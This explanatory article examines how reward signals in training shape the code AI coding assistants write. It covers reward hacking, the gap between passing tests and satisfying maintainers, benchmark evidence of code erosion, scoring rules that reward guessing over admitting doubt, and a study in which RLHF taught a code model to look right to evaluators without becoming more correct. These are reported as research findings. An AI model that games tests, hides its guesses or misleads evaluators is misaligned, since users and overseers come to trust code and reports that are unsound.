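# How reward signals and the cost of follow-up requests shape the code an AI assistant writes

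## What is a coding assistant trained to do, and which conditions can change its code?

A coding assistant is a language model that writes or edits code when a person describes a program or a fault in ordinary language. Developers call it a coding agent when it also runs commands, opens and changes files, and works through many steps alone. Training can reward code that works far more easily than code that another person can understand, correct and add to. It is often clear within minutes whether code works, but people learn how easy it is to work on only when someone tries, perhaps months later.

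### How companies make a coding assistant

Training usually has three stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of documents and code. The training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token the author wrote more probable. The collection includes both carefully designed libraries and hasty scripts, and the model can learn to write code like either.

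In the second stage, trainers show the model requests paired with good responses to imitate. For a coding agent, each example is the record of a whole solved task, including every file opened, command run and edit made. The training method *OPRD* (2026) divides this stage into two parts, using successful coding records first and then examples of following instructions. It includes the second part because a model with good coding skills may still ignore a user's requirement or a test error already in its context.

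Reinforcement learning is the third stage. The model produces attempts, and each receives a number, called the reward signal. The training program then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An episode is one complete attempt, from the request to the reward. For a short programming exercise, an episode may be a single answer. In the open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), an agent runs tens or hundreds of commands in an episode before a set of tests produces the reward.

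A common way to turn rewards into adjustments is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, set out step by step. The model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt *i* has a reward rᵢ, and the program computes how far that reward lies from the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

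Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and attempts with a negative A less probable. Only differences in reward carry information, so *Rufus-Air* drops any group in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. If every attempt passed but one was much tidier than the others, training doesn't use that difference.

The number can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The assistant is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the assistant's outputs drift from those of an earlier version of the model.

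In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces the reward model. For code, this is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the expected result for a given input. Robeyns and Aitchison describe a simple case in which trainers pair a request, such as one for a function that generates Fibonacci numbers, with some tests, run the model's code, and reward the model if the tests pass. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the reward is instead the share of target checks passed, and it drops to zero if the new code breaks a test of existing behaviour.

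The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the whole training sequence for one product. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with a built-in assistant, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. It continued pretraining on mostly code, added a short imitation phase on selected coding tasks, and then ran reinforcement learning in copies of real editor sessions. These later stages raised the model's score on Cursor's own benchmark from 36.0 to 61.3.

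### The goal and the number that stands in for it

The true objective, R\*, is how good an output really is for the people who asked for it. Nobody can compute R\* for a piece of software, so trainers use a measurable proxy reward, R, such as the number of tests passed. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between R and R\*, which Wang and colleagues define through rankings. If output *a* is really better than output *b*, so that R\*(a) > R\*(b), a faithful proxy must also score *a* above *b*, not equal to it.

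Reward hacking is what happens when a model raises R in a way that does not serve R\*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the conditions for it. Write J(π) for the average reward that a way of behaving π earns under the proxy, and J\*(π) for what it earns under the true objective. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

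J(π) < J(π′) and J\*(π) > J\*(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then improves the score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, where cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 under the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2, so the proxy ranks the worse outcome higher. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned, the proxy never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, but it gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen.

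A reward that omits maintainability may lead a model simply to neglect the structure of its code. It may also lead to reward hacking, where the model gives up something people want in order to pass more tests. Untidy code that passes its tests is therefore not, on its own, evidence of reward hacking, but neglect doesn't rule out hacking either. Skalse and colleagues prove that when behaviour can be random, as a language model's output normally is, two rewards that rank behaviours differently always leave room for hacking unless one of them is constant.

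Under Goodhart's law (Goodhart, 1975), a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits the economists Holmström and Milgrom with proving a related result in 1991, that employees with several tasks shift effort from the hard-to-measure ones to the easy-to-measure ones. The paper treats the training of an AI system as another case of the same problem.

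A proxy can go wrong in more than one way. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish three, and each has a counterpart in code:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy contains the right things in the wrong proportions, as when a reward counts readability but gives it almost no weight.
- **Ontological error:** the proxy uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as the number of comments in place of clarity.
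- **Scope error:** the proxy measures too small a region of space or time. A reward that arrives when the episode ends cannot include the work of changing the code next year.

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated settings, including road traffic and blood-sugar control, and trained models on them. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, but the real aim was short journeys. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck. These were small, specialised models, so the numbers do not apply to coding assistants, but the experiment shows that greater ability can make a faulty reward more harmful.

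### What maintainability means

The usual reference is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for the quality of software and related products, whose current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) divides quality into nine characteristics. One is functional suitability, which includes functional correctness, the capability to give accurate results. Another is maintainability, which is how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product, including correcting it, improving it and adapting it to new requirements, according to the definition reproduced on arc42, a reference site on software quality.

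The reference page *Maintainability* lists five components. Modularity means that a change to one part has little effect on the others. Reusability means that a part can serve in more than one system. Analysability is how easily a maintainer can find the cause of a failure or predict what a change will affect, and modifiability is how easily they can make that change without introducing defects. Testability is how easily someone can set up and run tests.

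Some of this can be measured from the code itself. A draft ISO/IEC measurement standard (2026) includes the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through the code, stays under a chosen limit. Other measures require a record of past changes. One compares how long modifications took with how long people expected them to take, a figure that doesn't exist when a training episode ends. The answer may also depend on the maintainer, whose skill and knowledge affect the effort required, according to a technical report by Kazman and colleagues quoted by arc42.

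*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, uses the same standard to separate correctness from maintainability, and never combines them into one score. The two programs below show why. Both price items for a shop that charges 1 euro to send a letter and 5 euros to send a parcel.

```python
# Program A
RATES = {"letter": 1, "parcel": 5}
def price(kind, n): return n * RATES[kind]
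def label(kind, n): return f"{n} {kind}: {price(kind, n)} EUR"
```

# Program B
def price(kind, n): return n * 5 if kind == "parcel" else n
def label(kind, n):
    return f"{n} {kind}: {n * 5 if kind == 'parcel' else n} EUR"
```

Programs A and B give identical results for letters and parcels, so both pass any test that uses only those items. Then the shop adds express items at 9 euros. A developer only has to add one entry to the table in Program A, but has to find and change two formulas in Program B. If the developer changes only the first formula, the customer pays 9 euros but the label shows 1. If the developer forgets both, Program B charges the letter price for express items and reports no error.

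If the reward consists of tests on letters and parcels, R(A) = R(B), although R\*(A) > R\*(B) for any shop that expects to change its prices or its range. If both programs are in the same GRPO group, they receive the same advantage, so training makes both more probable to the same degree and does not favor the better-structured A.

### Conditions of training and conditions of use

Two kinds of circumstance can lead an assistant to write Program B. The first is the conditions of training, which are what the reward is based on, when an episode ends, and whether a user is present to answer questions. These conditions change the model because they determine how training updates its parameters.

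In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, the KwaiKAT Team rewrites its task descriptions to be complete and removes the ambiguous ones. The agent must then solve each task from the description, the existing code and the tests alone. This makes the reward more reliable, but it also means that the agent practises on requests with few gaps and can't ask anyone about them. Real requests are less detailed. In the benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the median description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor compared it with.

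Conditions of use are the circumstances of the current task, including the user's instructions, any visible tests (those the assistant can see or run while it works), and the price and delay of another request. They change what the model does without changing its parameters. For example, if a user adds the line "keep all rates in one table", the model may write Program A instead of Program B. The line has no effect on later sessions that omit it.

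The two kinds of condition call for different experiments. A researcher can study the effect of an instruction or a visible test by running one model twice and changing only that instruction or test. Studying a reward requires training two models that differ only in the reward, which costs far more. Comparing two commercial assistants can't isolate the reward's effect, because they also differ in data, size and tools. The two kinds of condition also interact, because training affects how strongly a model responds to an instruction or a test. Cursor trains its model with the same tools its customers use so that training resembles actual use.

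This section examines whether an assistant's code follows what is scored, and whether maintainability is rarely scored. Published research gives good support for the second claim. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that rewards based on running the code dominate. They note that readability is hard to combine with correctness, security and speed in a single number. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) knew of no earlier work that added a code-quality reward to test results.

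Training rarely rewards coding style, but some recent industrial recipes take it into account. KAT-Coder-V2.5's reward gives the most weight to passing all the tests, and its listed rule-based penalties cover problems such as repeated text and faulty tool calls. However, the team does consider respect for a project's conventions when scoring training examples to filter them. Cursor rewards coding style directly, alongside correctness and brevity.

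The first half of the claim is causal and harder to establish. A model might write Program B because nothing in training favoured Program A, because the human code it learned from often looks like Program B, or because it cannot yet plan a better structure in a large project.

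## Is code that passes its tests also code that can be maintained?

Code that passes its tests often can't be maintained. Program B is an invented example, but maintainers of real software reject a large share of the AI-written code that has passed its tests. Agents that keep building on their own code tend to make it longer and more tangled.

### How maintainers judge code that has passed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of a bug report or feature request, the project's code at that time, and tests that a correct change must pass. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the results of these tests with the judgements of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts.

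Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. For each change, they decided whether to accept it or ask for revisions, as they would for a real pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval). They did not know whether a person or a model had written it.

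Maintainers can be strict and inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

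Only part of this gap concerns maintainability. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are errors that the tests missed. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected changes had passed the tests and failed only on quality. Models with similar test results can also differ widely in the quality of their code. The maintainers reviewed almost the same number of test-passing changes from GPT-5 (61) as from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but GPT-5 did much worse on quality.

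METR helped the models by removing stray debugging files from their changes and telling the maintainers not to object to missing tests. The models were at a disadvantage in other ways, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and does not present the gap as a limit on what models can do. The changes were small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines, and the newest model dated from late 2025.

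*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of newer models, with 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write. The maintainers set the conditions a change must meet before they would accept it, and a change that misses any of them scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores mix correctness with quality, so they don't measure maintainability alone. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

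One of its tasks gives an example of code that works but is hard to maintain. A C++ project needed a single function to print warnings to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to standard error. The output is the same today, but if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, only the first line of each warning will go there. Program B has the same weakness because it also stores one decision in two places.

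### Agents that extend their own code

METR's models made small changes to projects that people had designed, whereas the agents in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) start from an empty folder and build on their own designs. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives further requirements and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the structure, and it never sees the tests.

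In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then for searching by code structure, and finally for three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the first version has a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint.

The researchers measured the quality of the code in two ways, neither of which depends on the tests. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function *f* first gets a mass:

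mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity (its count of separate paths), and SLOC is its number of lines of source code. Then:

Erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

The second measure is verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

Verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines of code

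A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. The researchers wrote 137 search rules to find the wasteful patterns.

Suppose a 200-line program has three functions. The first has 100 lines and a complexity of 20, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. The second has 36 lines and a complexity of 10, so its mass is 10 × √36 = 60. The third has 64 lines and a complexity of 5, so its mass is 5 × √64 = 40. Only the first is above the complexity limit of 10, so erosion is 200 / 300 = 0.67. If 30 lines match a wasteful pattern, 40 are duplicates and 10 of these are both, verbosity is 60 / 200 = 0.30.

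Because of the limit of 10, a small edit can sharply change the erosion of a small program. If one more branch raises the second function's complexity to 11 and its length stays the same, erosion rises to 266 / 306 = 0.87. Averages over many programs are therefore more informative than any single score.

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line tool whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, and the model never wrote a shared helper.

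The researchers also measured 473 human-maintained Python repositories (project folders with their full history of changes). The latest versions averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. Popularity made little difference, since little-known hobby projects averaged 0.33 and 0.21. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human repositories, and verbosity in 68%, but the typical increase between measurements was about five times larger for the agents on erosion and more than six times larger on verbosity.

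These ratios should be read with some caution. The rules for wasteful code draw partly on complaints about AI-written code, so they may flag models' habits more readily than people's. The steps between measurements also differ, since an agent adds a whole set of features while a repository moves from one sampled change to another. Duplication can also have a reason, as in the popular library transformers, which scores 0.45 for verbosity, above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate and largely repeated file for each type of model.

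It is also unclear how much erosion makes later work harder. If it does, agents should fail more often after a checkpoint that left their code badly eroded. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no such link, with a correlation of −0.018 between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate. Erosion's correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. Human maintainers might struggle more than agents with an eroded program, but none took part in the experiment.

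### Asking for better code

The same researchers tested whether an instruction could prevent the decline. In an "anti-slop" prompt, they told the agent to keep its code clean and avoid problems such as oversized functions, needless checks, long chains of conditions and variables used only once. The table shows how the averages changed for the three models they tried the prompt on.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully solved | Cost per checkpoint |
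|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

With a paragraph of instructions, two of the three models wrote code that was less eroded than the average human repository. So these models can write better-structured code than they do by default. But the instructions mostly improved the starting point. The code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, except with GPT-5.4, whose code ended up better than it began. A second prompt, which told the agent to plan first and tidy up afterwards, gave smaller improvements.

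It is hard to judge how much the instruction reduces correctness. GPT-5.5 solved about 11 fewer checkpoints out of 196 with it, but an early mistake can make every later checkpoint of a problem fail, because the old tests run again each time. When only the new tests counted, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the instruction (25.5% against 23.5%) and GPT-5.5 did worse (24.0% against 28.1%). Such instructions don't always improve quality, either. In Kadam's comparison of quality techniques at equal budgets, asking for quality in a single request increased the number of issues that an automatic analyser found.

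### Newer models

In November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page had scores for several newer models. Snorkel AI helps fund the benchmark. The effort setting in the table controls how much a model reasons before and while it works.

| Code written by | Effort | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (473 repositories) | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |
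| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra high | 0.66 | 0.38 | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 0.70 | 0.35 | 14.3% |

Verbosity has mostly fallen, and GPT-6 Astra's is now below the human average. The comparison with humans is rough because the leaderboard describes a larger set of rules than the paper does. Anthropic's models have improved on erosion at the highest effort setting, but GPT-6 Astra's code is more eroded than GPT-5.5's.

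The two rows for Claude Opus 5.5 use the same model and tool version. With more effort, the model wrote much better-structured code but solved slightly fewer checkpoints, and the cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17. The amount of computation the user paid for, which is a condition of use, changed the structure of the code.

Kadam's results also point to improvement. Across thirteen current models, the more capable ones tended to write more maintainable and more secure code, though not faster code. This is evidence against the idea that the gap between passing tests and being maintainable must widen as models improve at the tests. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the rate at which maintainers accepted the code. When it counted only models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1,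 which is too uncertain to show a widening gap.

### AI-written code in real projects

Benchmarks leave out the people who review, correct and sometimes throw away what an assistant writes. To see what happens with them included, He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor and 1,380 similar projects that did not. They dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over the same period. In its simplest form:

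effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

The subtraction removes any trend that affects both groups equally. It measures the effect of Cursor only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. They showed no sign of diverging in the months before adoption.

After adoption, the complexity of the projects' code was 41.6% higher than the comparison predicted, and an automatic analyser gave 30.3% more warnings. Both increases lasted, but the gain in speed was temporary. The number of lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month and was back to normal after two months. Projects whose complexity or warnings had grown also tended to add fewer lines the following month.

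Most of the increase came from having more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and complexity was 9% higher. The 9% figure is the better guide to whether an assistant writes more complicated code than people do, but the larger, unadjusted figure is closer to what maintainers face, since they maintain all of the code.

A settings file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much of the code came from it. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make the measured effect smaller. He et al. suggest that the extra complexity may come from training that prioritizes passing tests over readability, but they have no data on how the models were trained, so this is a guess.

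Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, studied individual changes instead of whole projects. They collected about 302,600 commits (saved changes) that carried the label of one of five AI assistants, from 6,299 public projects. They then used static analysis, which searches code for faults without running it, on the files before and after each commit.

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, but those commits introduced 484,366 in total. Of these issues, 89.3% were code smells, patterns that make code harder to understand or change but do not stop it from working. The most common was an error handler that catches every kind of error, which can hide a real fault. Of the issues the researchers could trace, 22.7% remained in the project's latest version. The share was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old,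 which suggests that developers remove most issues early or not at all.

These numbers do not show that assistants write worse code than people. The researchers had no reliable set of purely human commits to compare with, and smells in human code can also survive for a long time. The same AI-written commits removed 439,817 smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, though they added more correctness and security issues than they removed. Some issues, such as an unused variable, may survive because they do no harm. About 14% of the issues the researchers checked by hand were false alarms. Their tools also do not check for flaws in a program's overall design, where SlopCodeBench found some of the worst problems.

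### When tests reject good code

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that the description left open. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention.

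In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A developer who solved the problem with clean code but gave the function a different name would fail before any checks ran. In another case, the original human change fixed three faults, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%, and the rest may include more. METR found only 1 issue in 27 where the tests had rejected a change that a maintainer would accept, and correcting for such errors barely changed its main result. The two findings are compatible because METR's sample was small and came from three projects, and because a change can deserve to pass the tests and still fall short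 of what a maintainer would accept.

The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions, which must have been in its training data. This inflates test scores, but it probably does not explain METR's gap, because a model that reproduces the human fix is likely to submit code that maintainers approve of.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, so a correct fix can fail, and others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers reported the second fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Test results can therefore be an unreliable measure of correctness, let alone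 maintainability.

### What else could explain the gap

A reward that ignores maintainability would lead to a gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. But at least four other causes could also produce such a gap, alone or together with the reward.

Models may have picked up the habits of human programmers, whose code has many of the same faults. Erosion rises in about half of human repositories, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted. Imitation does not easily explain why the agents' code is twice as eroded as that of even obscure hobby projects. But training data also include tutorials, exercises and abandoned scripts, whose quality nobody in these studies measured.

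Limited ability is another possible explanation. Planning a structure that will survive several rounds of new requirements is harder than making the next test pass. The improvement in newer models fits this explanation. So does a study by Paul and colleagues, cited by Kadam, which found more code smells in models' Java code than in professional solutions, with a gap that widened as tasks became more complex. But limited ability is probably not the full explanation, because the same models wrote far better-structured code when given the anti-slop prompt. The prompt mostly failed to change the decline over time, so limited ability may explain more of that decline than of the flaws in a first draft.

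Maintainers also know things about their project that a model may not, such as which conventions matter, which parts will soon change, and why an odd piece of code is there. Some of this isn't written down anywhere, and a short bug report contains very little of it. A model that ignores a convention it has never seen lacks information, and a different reward might not fix that. Missing information could explain some of METR's rejections. It explains less of the erosion in SlopCodeBench, where the agent wrote all the code itself, so it had no existing conventions to learn, although it did not know which requirements would come next.

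Finally, the models in METR's study had no chance to revise, yet their code was compared with finished human changes, most of which had already been reviewed. In everyday use, people can ask for corrections, and the results look better. Watanabe and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. This figure is not directly comparable with METR's, because developers choose which changes to submit and many of these needed human revision first. But it suggests that part of the gap closes when someone reviews the code and asks for another version. Training can also leave out this step. A recipe like KAT-Coder-V2.5's gives the agent no practice in improving its code after a maintainer's review.

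## Why does training favour answers that look complete?

An answer that looks complete can score higher in training than one that admits a gap. Automatic graders often give an admission of doubt the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but not lower it. Human raters also approve some work because it looks right, and a model trained on their approval can learn to produce more work like that.

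### When an admission of doubt earns nothing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with students taking an exam. A blank answer gets no points and a guess may get one, so students should always guess if wrong answers aren't penalised.

Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, then:

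expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0

Answering is better whenever p is above zero, even if the model has only one chance in a hundred of being right.

The result changes if wrong answers cost points. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The expected score for answering becomes:

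p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
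| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The same scoring directly affects training with GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gives two right answers, five wrong guesses and one "I don't know". With no penalty for wrong guesses, the right answers get an advantage of 1.73, while the wrong guesses and the "I don't know" all get −0.58, so training makes "I don't know" less probable to the same degree as a wrong guess. With a penalty of 3, the right answers get 1.46, the wrong guesses −0.76 and the "I don't know" 0.90, so training makes "I don't know" more probable.

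Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer as right or wrong, with no penalty for a wrong answer and no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench is one of the nine, because a code change either passes the tests or doesn't. The researchers argue that this scoring matters even when a benchmark isn't the training reward, because companies choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores.

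*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, reports a test of a simple way to reduce false answers. Four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions twice each, and a model withheld its answer if its two attempts disagreed. This reduced both errors and right answers, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the method raised the score at every penalty for errors they tried.

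The models withheld more answers when the stated penalty for an error was higher, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues found that, without the extra check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a reply to the 2025 paper, points out that the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, saying that if a reward model scores detail and confidence above accuracy, training against it also leads to detailed inventions.

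A larger gap in the argument is that the arithmetic shows the best strategy under a scoring rule, but not that training on the rule makes models guess. The experiment with four models changed their instructions without training them. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some false answers arise earlier, in pretraining. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. On their account, scoring explains why later training fails to remove such errors.

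### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual questions in six fields, including software engineering. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is really a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers / all answers that are not right

The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20 has a guessing rate of 50%, although it gets only a fifth of the questions wrong.

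Rates differ widely among leading models. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest, at 4% and 11%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

The ranking of models depends on what an error costs. The benchmark's published figures for two models are enough to work out roughly how each would score under three rules:

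| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, so a company that counted only right answers would prefer it. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once each error loses a point. The last column, which deducts 3 points per error, is only an illustration, because the models might answer differently if they were told about that penalty.

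Overall, models are guessing less. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best models scored only slightly above 0 under the rule that deducts 1 point for each error. The best score is now 54, although the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

These rates can't be compared with those from other tests. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same day (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model is far higher, partly because it excludes correct answers from the calculation.

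A coding assistant also has to guess, but usually about what the user wants. Suppose the shop in the earlier example asks for express delivery at 9 euros and doesn't say whether that is per item or per order. In an episode where nobody can reply, an assistant that stops to ask fails the tests, while one that picks a reading may pass.

Tests do not explain why an assistant would hide its guess, though. If the reward depends only on the tests, an assistant that adds "I assumed 9 euros per item" gets the same reward as one that doesn't disclose its guess. Such a reward favours delivering something over giving up, but training can favour a confident description only if a person or model reads the description and scores it.

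### Training on what evaluators approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes a model better at its task or only at looking right. Their code experiment used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and is very small by current standards.

The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. They first trained the model to imitate correct solutions and kept this version for comparison, then applied reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

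The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. The simplest tests were those that the model's earlier programs passed most often.

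The shop example shows what this reward misses:

```python
def price(kind, n): return 5 if kind == "parcel" else n
```

This function gives the right price for one letter and for one parcel, so it would earn the full reward if those were the only tests. But it charges 5 euros for two parcels, which should cost 10.

Ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. Across 250 problems, the share of programs they approved was 14.3 percentage points higher after the reinforcement learning, while the share that were correct barely changed.

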